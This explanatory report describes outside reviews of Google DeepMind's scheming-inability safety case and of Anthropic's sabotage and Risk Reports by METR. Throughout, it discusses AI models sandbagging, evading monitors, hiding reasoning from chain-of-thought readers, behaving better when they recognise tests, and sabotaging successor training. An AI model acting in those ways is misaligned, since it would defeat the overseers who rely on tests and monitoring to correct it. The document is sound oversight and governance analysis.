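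Those figures are invented. Barrett and colleagues thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much, so they used verbal ratings from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead of numbers.

The evidence received a "moderate" rating for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show exceptional stealth on these tasks and that current models do not reliably show the kind of situational awareness the tasks measure. It received only a "weak" rating for the claims a decision would depend on, which are that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness that matter in real use.

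Two of the five stealth tasks provide most of the support, because a model could pass them only by covering its tracks or getting past a monitor. Poor results on the other three could just as well reflect weak planning or a lack of persuasiveness. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks require the model to notice an obstacle in its own settings and remove it, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven. Most tasks also last a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

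No behavioural test can fully distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that does but doesn't act on it. Barrett and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging. That is a lot to ask, and they don't explain what would count as proof. But they also point out that Google DeepMind didn't apply any technique to reduce the risk of sandbagging or estimate how the safety case's conclusion would change if sandbagging had occurred, both of which it could have done.

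### Open defeaters and three counter-cases

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticized each other's work. Google DeepMind had already identified at least ten of the defeaters on their final list, including that an AI system can act faster than the people watching it and that the groups of humans used for comparison were small.

Phuong and colleagues called their defeaters important but said the safety case would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that Google DeepMind had accepted the residual risks, but the company had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues want a risk assessment and a recorded acceptance for every remaining defeater. They did not estimate their own confidence in the top-level claim because they thought an estimate would mean little while the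 logic was in dispute.

They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system is dangerous, so it has to prove less than the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed.

The first counter-case is that test results cannot justify the conclusion. Besides the weaknesses in these particular tests, the reviewers argue that no testing of a system from the outside could be enough. Safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of about one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers don't say whether the one-in-a-billion figure is per hour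 or per year, which matters a great deal, but the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be far too few either way.

The second is about human oversight. The safety case assumes that people will watch AI systems at least as well as they watch employees, but it doesn't describe who reviews what, how quickly they can step in or how they would shut the model down. AI systems can produce more work than anyone can read, and copies of one model may all fail in the same way. Reviewers also get tired and come to trust the machine. One of Google DeepMind's own tests gives some support to this concern, since models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Oversight also becomes circular if AI systems help write the software that later monitors AI systems.

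The third counter-case is that Google DeepMind tested the product but gave no assurance about the organisation. A test result applies to one version of a model, and the company may deploy a slightly different one. The test software might contain errors, or the model might have had a chance to tamper with it. Managers might weaken oversight to save money, a danger the safety case lists. The organisational failures behind the Nimrod accident partly support this counter-case. A board can also act on it more easily than on the other two, because directors can find out who has the authority to stop a release, even though they can't judge a stealth test.

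Barrett and colleagues add that a safety case should name the company, rather than individual employees, as its author. The company takes responsibility for the release, and people are uncomfortable criticizing a colleague's work or hearing their own criticized.

### How far to trust the review

The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether anyone had used it for one. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, which suggests that it played some part in a deployment decision. But version 3.0 of the framework, which the reviewers consulted, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the paper was research, several complaints are much weaker, because research papers rarely include a hazard log or a signed acceptance of risk. The objections to the premises apply either way. For example,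 if severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, the first premise is false.

Many of the findings also concern information that is missing from the published paper but that the company may have had internally. The reviewers write that if a description of the system exists, the paper did not include it, and they attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to one company. A board member or internal auditor at Google DeepMind should treat these findings as a list of documents to request.

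The review has contradictions of its own. In one appendix, the reviewers treat two of the stealth tasks as almost uninformative, but in another they count them as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim. In one passage they say the safety case requires "top-human level" situational awareness, although elsewhere they correctly report that it requires only a basic level. They also found the results of the confirmation exercise "not directly useful", yet they include the "weak" ratings in their summary of findings. These contradictions make the ratings look less reliable, though they don't resolve the problems with the first premise.

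The evidence that Assurance 2.0 itself helped is weak. Bloomfield co-developed the method and co-wrote the review, and no second team reviewed the same safety case without using the method. Many of the concerns had already come up when the members first read the document alone, but they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so that reading wasn't independent of the method either.

The review came out as a preprint, before formal peer review. The International Conference on Machine Learning now lists the paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, on its 2026 site. The listing alone doesn't show whether the paper passed the main conference's peer review or a workshop's lighter checks.

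In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team has since reported that the company used the tests in its formal risk assessment of a later model, Gemini 3 Pro (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The objections to the tests therefore matter more now than when the paper might have been only research. Shah and Farquhar do not mention the review, but some of the work they describe is relevant to the counter-case about oversight. The team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into AI agents used inside the company. It also studies a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, on the theory that a model can't do a difficult task without writing down something informative. Both would give a future safety case better evidence about oversight than a comparison with employees, if the company publishes how well they work.

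Outside reviewers will also have to work faster to influence a release. The safety case was meant to hold for about four months, but the review took three months and appeared eleven months after the paper. Barrett and colleagues suggest that closer contact could have saved time, because they could have rejected the document after their first reading and asked for the missing system description and risk analysis before spending weeks on the evidence.

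## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's first reviews

Barrett and colleagues had to judge Google DeepMind's safety case from the published paper, but when METR reviewed Anthropic's documents, the company showed it passages withheld from the public and answered its questions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, METR reviewed two "sabotage reports" in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's intentions.

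Each of Anthropic's sabotage reports covered particular models. Its policy now requires a broader document, the Risk Report, at regular intervals. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new rules, includes a section on sabotage.

### What a Risk Report has to contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary safety framework for catastrophic risks. The first version appeared in September 2023. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and four rounds of amendments had brought it to version 3.4 by 8 July.

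In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's fall short. Otherwise, the policy sets no risk level at which Anthropic must stop, although the company says it may pause whenever it sees fit. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the reasoning in a Risk Report is good enough without a fixed limit to compare it against.

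The policy requires each Risk Report to cover:

- the catastrophic risks that Anthropic assesses, and how it chose them
- test results and other evidence about what the models can do and how they behave
- the safeguards in place, and how well they work
- the risk that remains from each threat after those safeguards, and the risk overall
- whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk, and why
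- changes since the last report, including lapses in safeguards, missed goals and decisions to use new models internally.

Most of this would also belong in a safety case, but a Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly more risk than earlier ones through misalignment or automated research. The item on changes is especially useful to an auditor because Anthropic has to either maintain a safeguard as described in one report or disclose the deviation, usually in the next report.

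Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public.

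### Who approves it

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any training or release. They ordinarily make these decisions before sending them, along with the report and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors.

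Approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive is normally enough for a risk report. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends in major part on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The extra check makes sense, because every developer could say the same about its competitors. The policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would therefore decide whether the argument played a "major role". An internal auditor could usefully review how the officer made that decision.

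Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice problems. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to receive the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some material was very sensitive and the company was growing.

An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not cover whether the conclusions are right, so a board that relied on it alone would have the kind of procedural audit Haddon-Cave criticized.

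### When an outsider has to review it

Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". Redactions count as significant if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. Any one of the board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide whether the redactions meet that test.

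A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. For a model to cross it, Anthropic would have to conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress had doubled. A doubling would count only if automation was a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to lead to still faster progress.

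Doubling the pace of progress is a steeper requirement than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year brings two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not be enough, because progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to effort. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) calls "highly capable" a very high bar in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

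In July, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, since the trend might simply continue. This settled a doubtful case in favor of less review. The rule is a reasonable way to define the start of runaway progress, but a worse way to decide when outsiders should read a Risk Report, because a company that has handed much of its research to AI is harder to oversee even if the overall pace stays the same.

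The reviewers must be experts in testing dangerous capabilities and must have reasons to be candid. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with people there, and the Trust must approve the choice. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it, so a damning review could only make them reconsider. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust do theirs. That would help the directors, but the outside reviews would still come after the executives' approval.

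In version 3.2 of its policy, on 29 April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust a way around the two conditions. The Trust can now request an outside review of a whole Risk Report or any section of it, and Anthropic must carry it out. Outsiders can verify that the Trust has this power but may not be able to tell whether it has used it, because the policy allows these reviews to be private and does not require anyone to announce a request. The Trust contributed the closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish the report annually, so the Trust could use its commentary to say each year whether it had requested a review.

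### The pilot review

METR and Anthropic tried out this kind of review before the policy described it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on 28 October 2025 and dealt with two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR first set out Anthropic's argument and the evidence it had seen, then commented on the redactions. It assessed the report under four headings:

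- adequacy of information: whether the report contains enough evidence to judge the risk
- analytical rigor: whether the reasoning is sound
- areas of disagreement: which important claims the reviewers do not accept, and why
- risk reduction recommendations: what the developer should do next.

The same headings now appear in Anthropic's policy as the required contents of an outside review. Assessing them separately is sensible because a report's evidence can be good but its reasoning bad, or its conclusion correct but unsupported. A review helps a board mainly by showing how much each objection matters. METR called the pilot report's evidence reasonably complete because a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion in only a few places. A director can apply the same test to any safety document by asking what missing evidence would change the decision.

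Anthropic claimed that the sabotage risk from the two models was "very low but not negligible", and that the same would hold for later models within a stated scope. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The concern is greatest inside an AI company, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

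Anthropic argued, in part, that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people reading its chain of thought would have a chance to notice any sabotage it was planning. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't said precisely which tasks it meant. A model may need a lot of written reasoning to plan a complicated attack but very little to notice that a situation looks like a test. METR did not think the claim covered such simple reasoning, so it suspected that Anthropic was overconfident about both the model's inclinations and the reliability of its monitoring. METR's objection is an undercutting defeater because evidence about complex tasks gives little support to a conclusion about simple ones.

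METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not necessarily have made obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4, and said the objection had only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. It recommended that Anthropic track incidents, run more tests and filter its training data.

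METR read the pilot report both with and without the redactions, and it obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic (2025) had redacted text that might help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it. Anthropic asked METR and its own Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. METR found them justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers of the public version can't check this, because they can't compare the reason given for each redaction with the text that was removed.

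Still, METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith. It acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer with access to private documents can find gaps in an argument, but cannot confirm from that access alone that the documents are complete.

Anthropic had written that the sabotage risk was "very low", and METR agreed that it was "low". The difference may be accidental, but by August 2026 Anthropic was using the two phrases as separate ratings, and moving from one to the other made the news. A company and its reviewer need to define such phrases if they use them to state their agreement.

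### One sabotage report, two reviews

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Its policy at the time required a detailed case about misalignment risks once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that it was getting harder to be sure and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. However, it had already promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

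Giving the report to reviewers anyway was a good way to handle uncertainty about whether the threshold had been reached. A company that waits for certainty may wait too long, especially if the people who make that judgment would prefer not to reach the threshold.

METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published a review of each. Counting the public texts, a reader might need to keep track of four documents:

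- the public version that Anthropic published on 10 February
- the unredacted version of 11 February, which METR reviewed first
- the version of 3 March, which METR reviewed second
- an updated public version, which METR expected to match the March text in content but not necessarily in wording.

METR advised readers to use the February review because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. Each review has an appendix that explains how the two differ. METR also promised another review if changes in the updated public version materially affected its opinions.

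During the pilot, Anthropic's report and METR's review each went through several revisions before anyone else saw them. That probably improved both documents, but readers couldn't easily tell which faults Anthropic had corrected only after METR found them. Publishing two reviews solves this problem. If METR had published only the March review, any fault Anthropic had fixed by then could have gone unrecorded. With only the February review, readers of the updated report might have looked for criticized passages that were no longer there.

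Version control is therefore part of the evidence. The report, the review and the approval should each give the date of the version they refer to, and someone should list what changed between versions and why. The record should also identify the policy in force, since Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, between the two versions METR reviewed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, also exists in an original and an updated version. In the Nimrod case, the fatal hazard went from "Open" to "Tolerable" between the handover and the accident, and a dated list of changes with reasons would have made a later reader more likely to question that change.

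### What METR found in the Opus 4.6 report

METR drew only part of its evidence from Anthropic. According to METR (2026), it used the system card, outside research, preliminary results from its own unreleased tests and its measurement of the model's "time horizon". This measurement estimates how long a task the model can handle, based on the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR had not collected the time-horizon data for this review, but the data informed its impression of what recent models could do and how readily they cheated. Anthropic supplied other materials and a version of the report with five extra passages, apparently the ones missing from the public text.

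METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but found fault with the reasoning in multiple places. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how well the tests and investigations would detect a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. METR saw a risk that "evaluation awareness" had weakened the results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

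METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. These known misses are stronger evidence of gaps in the assessment than the general worry about test awareness. They gave METR the impression that similar cases might remain undiscovered. METR recommended a deeper study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

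That qualification matters to anyone who wants to use the review to justify a release. Anthropic did not have weeks of public use as evidence when it decided to release the model, so the evidence it had then would have supported less confidence than METR expressed on publication. Weeks without an incident are also much better evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour than against rare or hidden sabotage. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years when people assumed it was safe. METR relied less than that on the deployment record, and openly presented it as one reason among several.

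A board that read only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would miss most of this. It should also ask which claims METR considered weak, and whether the company has since run the missing experiments or still relies on the model's good record.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, 30 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July, which is the longest gap the policy allows. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release.

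The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the part of these documents closest to a safety case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. Claim 3 is that undetected severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The four supporting sub-claims are that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

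The claim is thus stronger than any single line of evidence for it. This can be legitimate, because separate lines together can justify more confidence than any one of them. Suppose a director starts at even odds that there is no hidden misalignment, and each of the four lines multiplies those odds by four. If the lines are independent, she ends up at 256 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), or more than 99% confident. As with the two halves of Google DeepMind's second premise, most of that gain disappears if all the lines could be wrong for the same reason.

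The figures are invented, but a reviewer should still ask Anthropic the question. Experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from testing them, and a model that recognises tests could mislead people in the same way each time. Anthropic's list of limitations in the section includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. So METR's main objection to the Opus 4.6 report was still an open defeater six months later.

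Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors, but its review can't count as independent, because a misaligned model would be a poor judge of its own alignment. The Responsible Scaling Policy calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it.

METR published its review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. But the veto went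 further than the policy's standard terms for outside review, which restrict reviewers only from disclosing confidential information. Even an unused veto can affect what reviewers write, because they know about it. The reviewers expected later reviews to have different terms, and five days before their review was published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR.

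The Next Web considers the most serious disclosure to be the one in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations between contractors and the models. The gap was open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report. METR's early reviews could hardly have found it, because they were about sabotage. The policy's requirement to report lapses in safeguards worked, but only after the lapse had ended. An internal auditor who compared the safeguards described in a report with those actually running could have found it sooner.

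The public version of the August report also appears to have been more definite than the private one about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a figure close to the policy's own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up, but less than twofold. By Brinsa's account, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

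Brinsa's article is a second-hand account, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is consistent with it. METR, which had seen the private version of the report and extensive other data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

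## METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research

METR (2026) was more critical of the next document it reviewed, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this.

The worry is that AI models could speed up research so much that the rest of the world cannot adjust. Anthropic described how one country might gain a sudden military lead, and how models with dangerous goals might cause harm through the technology they develop. If models automated AI research itself, AI could progress extremely fast and create many other risks. Anthropic considered automated research the threat most likely to transform the world, but gave it only five pages in a report of more than a hundred.

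### The argument and its inferences

The argument is about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Each step depends on an inference that a reviewer can question.

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. *Inference: staff who have used the model can judge what it could do.*
2. So it cannot fully automate AI research. *Inference: automating all the work includes automating the junior part.*
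3. So it cannot fully automate research in any other key field, such as energy, robotics or weapons. *Inference: models will be able to automate AI research before they can automate the others.*
4. So the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low. *Inference: only full automation is dangerous.*

The soundest inference is that a model that can't do what junior researchers do can't automate AI research as a whole. It would fail only if a model could automate research another way, perhaps by running enormous numbers of cheap experiments. The other inferences are claims about people, models and fields of research, so they need evidence.

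Anthropic's wording also varied. It described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in the summary table, but as "not at (or very close to)" that point in the argument itself, which would also be true of a model that was fairly close. It then called the risk "low for the time being", and two pages later "very low".

### How a survey became the main evidence

Most of Anthropic's tests for automated research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The model scored at or near the maximum on one internal set of machine-learning tasks, so those tasks could no longer measure how capable it was. On another set, Anthropic had drawn a "rule-out" line at 0.6, based on the test designer's judgement. A score below the line would have been evidence that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

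Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model) could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

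The respondents thought the model could not work through an ambiguous, week-long task on its own and lacked the context about the organisation needed to set priorities. These comments are probably more useful than the count of answers, because a reviewer could design a test around each one.

The blogger thezvi criticized Anthropic's reliance on a survey as soon as Opus 4.6 came out. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he objected that Anthropic could no longer rule out the next safety level with its own methods and had released the model based on employees' opinions. He still thought the release was correct.

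### Sixteen answers, counted three ways

Anthropic's Risk Report summarized the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." According to METR, the system card for the same model gave a fuller account. METR learned one more fact from corresponding with Anthropic.

| Account | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | None of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. | The five different first answers, the follow-up and the unanswered question |
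| System card | Five people first gave answers other than "unlikely". When Anthropic followed up, it found that they had meant an easier or different threshold, or had since become more pessimistic about the model. | One of the five never directly answered the question. |
| METR's corrected wording | After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer. | How many had changed their answers, which METR explains separately |

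Eleven people answered "unlikely" at first, four more did after Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but if so, the survey has no answer from this person.

Anyone who compared the two public documents could have found the five original answers, but finding the missing one required access to private correspondence. An internal auditor could have found it by asking for the 16 completed forms and the follow-up messages and counting.

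The follow-up is itself a problem because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have noticed. METR also thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of these conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure, and METR called the problem minor.

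### Why "under 50%" cannot support "very low"

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

Suppose a model able to replace junior researchers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk would be 1 in 250 (0.40 × 0.01) if the respondents privately put the chance of replacement at 40%, and 1 in 20,000 if they put it at 0.5%. The survey result would be the same in both cases, though a board might well accept the second risk and refuse the first.

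The number of people who agreed doesn't help much either, because all 16 respondents were estimating the same chance. Their answers can't be multiplied like the failure rates of 16 independent brakes, which would all fail together only once in 65,536 times (0.5¹⁶) if each had a 50% chance of failing. Even if everyone had answered and judged perfectly, the survey would show only that the chance was below 50%.

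Anthropic could reply that replacing a junior researcher is a cautious threshold, since a company also needs senior researchers. This is a fair point and may be partly why the conclusion was right. But the argument then depends on how far a model that can replace a junior researcher is from automating all of the company's research. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "still far from full parity" and did not estimate how far.

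The forecast also covered only three months. Anthropic's next full Risk Report came out in August, well after that period had ended.

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "very unlikely (under 1%)" or letting people write in any percentage. Either change would have taken Anthropic almost no effort.

### METR's other objections

METR also objected to how Anthropic presented the survey to its staff. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is an "AI Safety Level", a tier of stronger safeguards in Anthropic's older policy. Staff read at the top that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording would nudge people towards lower answers, and recommended making it neutral.

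Sixteen is also a small sample. If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random from a large staff and all had said no, up to about 17% of the staff might still have said yes (at 95% confidence, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). METR called both the framing and the sample size minor problems, although its executive summary lists them beside the 50% problem as if all three were equally serious.

METR was more concerned about calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities match outcomes. Its experience running randomized trials on how AI tools affect software developers' productivity made it doubt that people can judge such effects well. It especially doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used. Poor calibration could make people overrate a model as easily as underrate it, so this objection weakens the survey without showing that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous.

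The staff's estimates of their own productivity gains give some support to METR's doubt. They ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the system card passage quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). Some of this spread may reflect differences between jobs.

Anthropic's report gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to defend it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect during METR's review, gives two reasons for testing only AI research: it probably suits the strengths of current models, and it is easier to assess. The first reason is relevant to the assumption but still needs data. The second explains why Anthropic would start with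 AI research, but is no reason to think that other fields are safer.

METR's objection about acceleration is probably the most important, because better survey answers wouldn't resolve it. Models could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people decided what to investigate. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it hadn't fully automated research, but AI progress might still become much faster.

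Anthropic had already recognised this danger in its policy. The threshold it quoted at the end of the section covers models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Most of the evidence was about full automation. On acceleration, Anthropic's best estimate, held with "low confidence", was that progress had been fairly steady over the past year. At least half of the survey's productivity estimates were a doubling or more. Doubling everyone's productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, but Anthropic should have explained why these estimates were compatible with a very low risk.

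### Why METR accepted the conclusion

With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It would have asked for much more information and might have upgraded some of its objections to "critical", its most serious rating.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 on its own software tasks and had seen early measurements from another test, MirrorCode. The public had been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used the model. METR found this material meaningful but thought it needed evidence from outside the company.

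The outside evidence is stronger for some fields than for others. METR's time-horizon tests cover software, and METR did not look deeply into whether the findings extend to other fields because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Its agreement with Anthropic about those fields therefore seems to depend heavily on the lack of public reports of breakthroughs. That lack is stronger evidence in fields where researchers publish their results than in AI or weapons research, where an organisation might keep a breakthrough secret.

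METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but was "uncertain" whether the limits Anthropic described were enough to call the risk even "low". These judgments are compatible because the first is about the risk itself and the second is about Anthropic's argument. Other evidence can suggest that a risk is very low even when the argument offered for that conclusion is weak.

An executive who wants to release a model could accurately tell the board that METR agreed with the company's conclusion. The board should also ask whether METR would have agreed based on the document's evidence alone. In this case it probably would not have, so the board should not accept the same kind of survey as the main evidence for the next model. As with the sabotage report, Anthropic did not have months of public use to draw on when it released Opus 4.6, and it will not have them for the next model either.

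The board could send the report back and ask for a version that includes the outside evidence and explains how it supports each step. It could also ask for a weaker conclusion. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic rated the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and a similar rating would have fitted the evidence on automated research better.

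### Nine weeks and two versions

The review took about nine weeks.

- 6 March: Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report, and the two sides began discussing it in a shared Slack channel.
- 25 March: METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements.
- 14 April: METR sent a draft of the review.
- 27 April: METR sent two versions of the review.
- 8 May: METR published both.

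By May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the February argument nor METR's own review applied to it. A board that received the review that month would have had a careful opinion of a model that was no longer Anthropic's most capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This limited the value of the veto, because people would have asked about a review that never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a review. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR obtained better terms in a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

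Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, and it did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the section. But the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that Anthropic left out of the report, and METR did not review whether those omissions were justified. Readers may not know that the omitted evidence exists, whereas they can see a blacked-out passage and ask about it.

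The original review covered the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated review took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it left out two objections. The first concerned the miscounted answer, which METR had called a significant problem. The second was that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic's report left out "modest", which made the result sound stronger than it was. Without these objections, METR had no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. METR recommended that people read the original review.

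It is unclear whether Anthropic made the corrections. A copy of the February report on Anthropic's servers has the original sentence about "none of the participants" and lacks the word "modest", and no revised edition has been found. If none exists, METR's updated review credits Anthropic with a correction it never made. Anthropic does correct other documents openly. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens with a dated changelog that records a correction to one phrase six days after publication.

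### How Anthropic argued the point later

In two later system cards, Anthropic compared each new model with an earlier one. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. In July, it judged Claude Opus 5 to be about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, and not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff. Such comparisons save work, but they are reliable only if the older model was assessed well.

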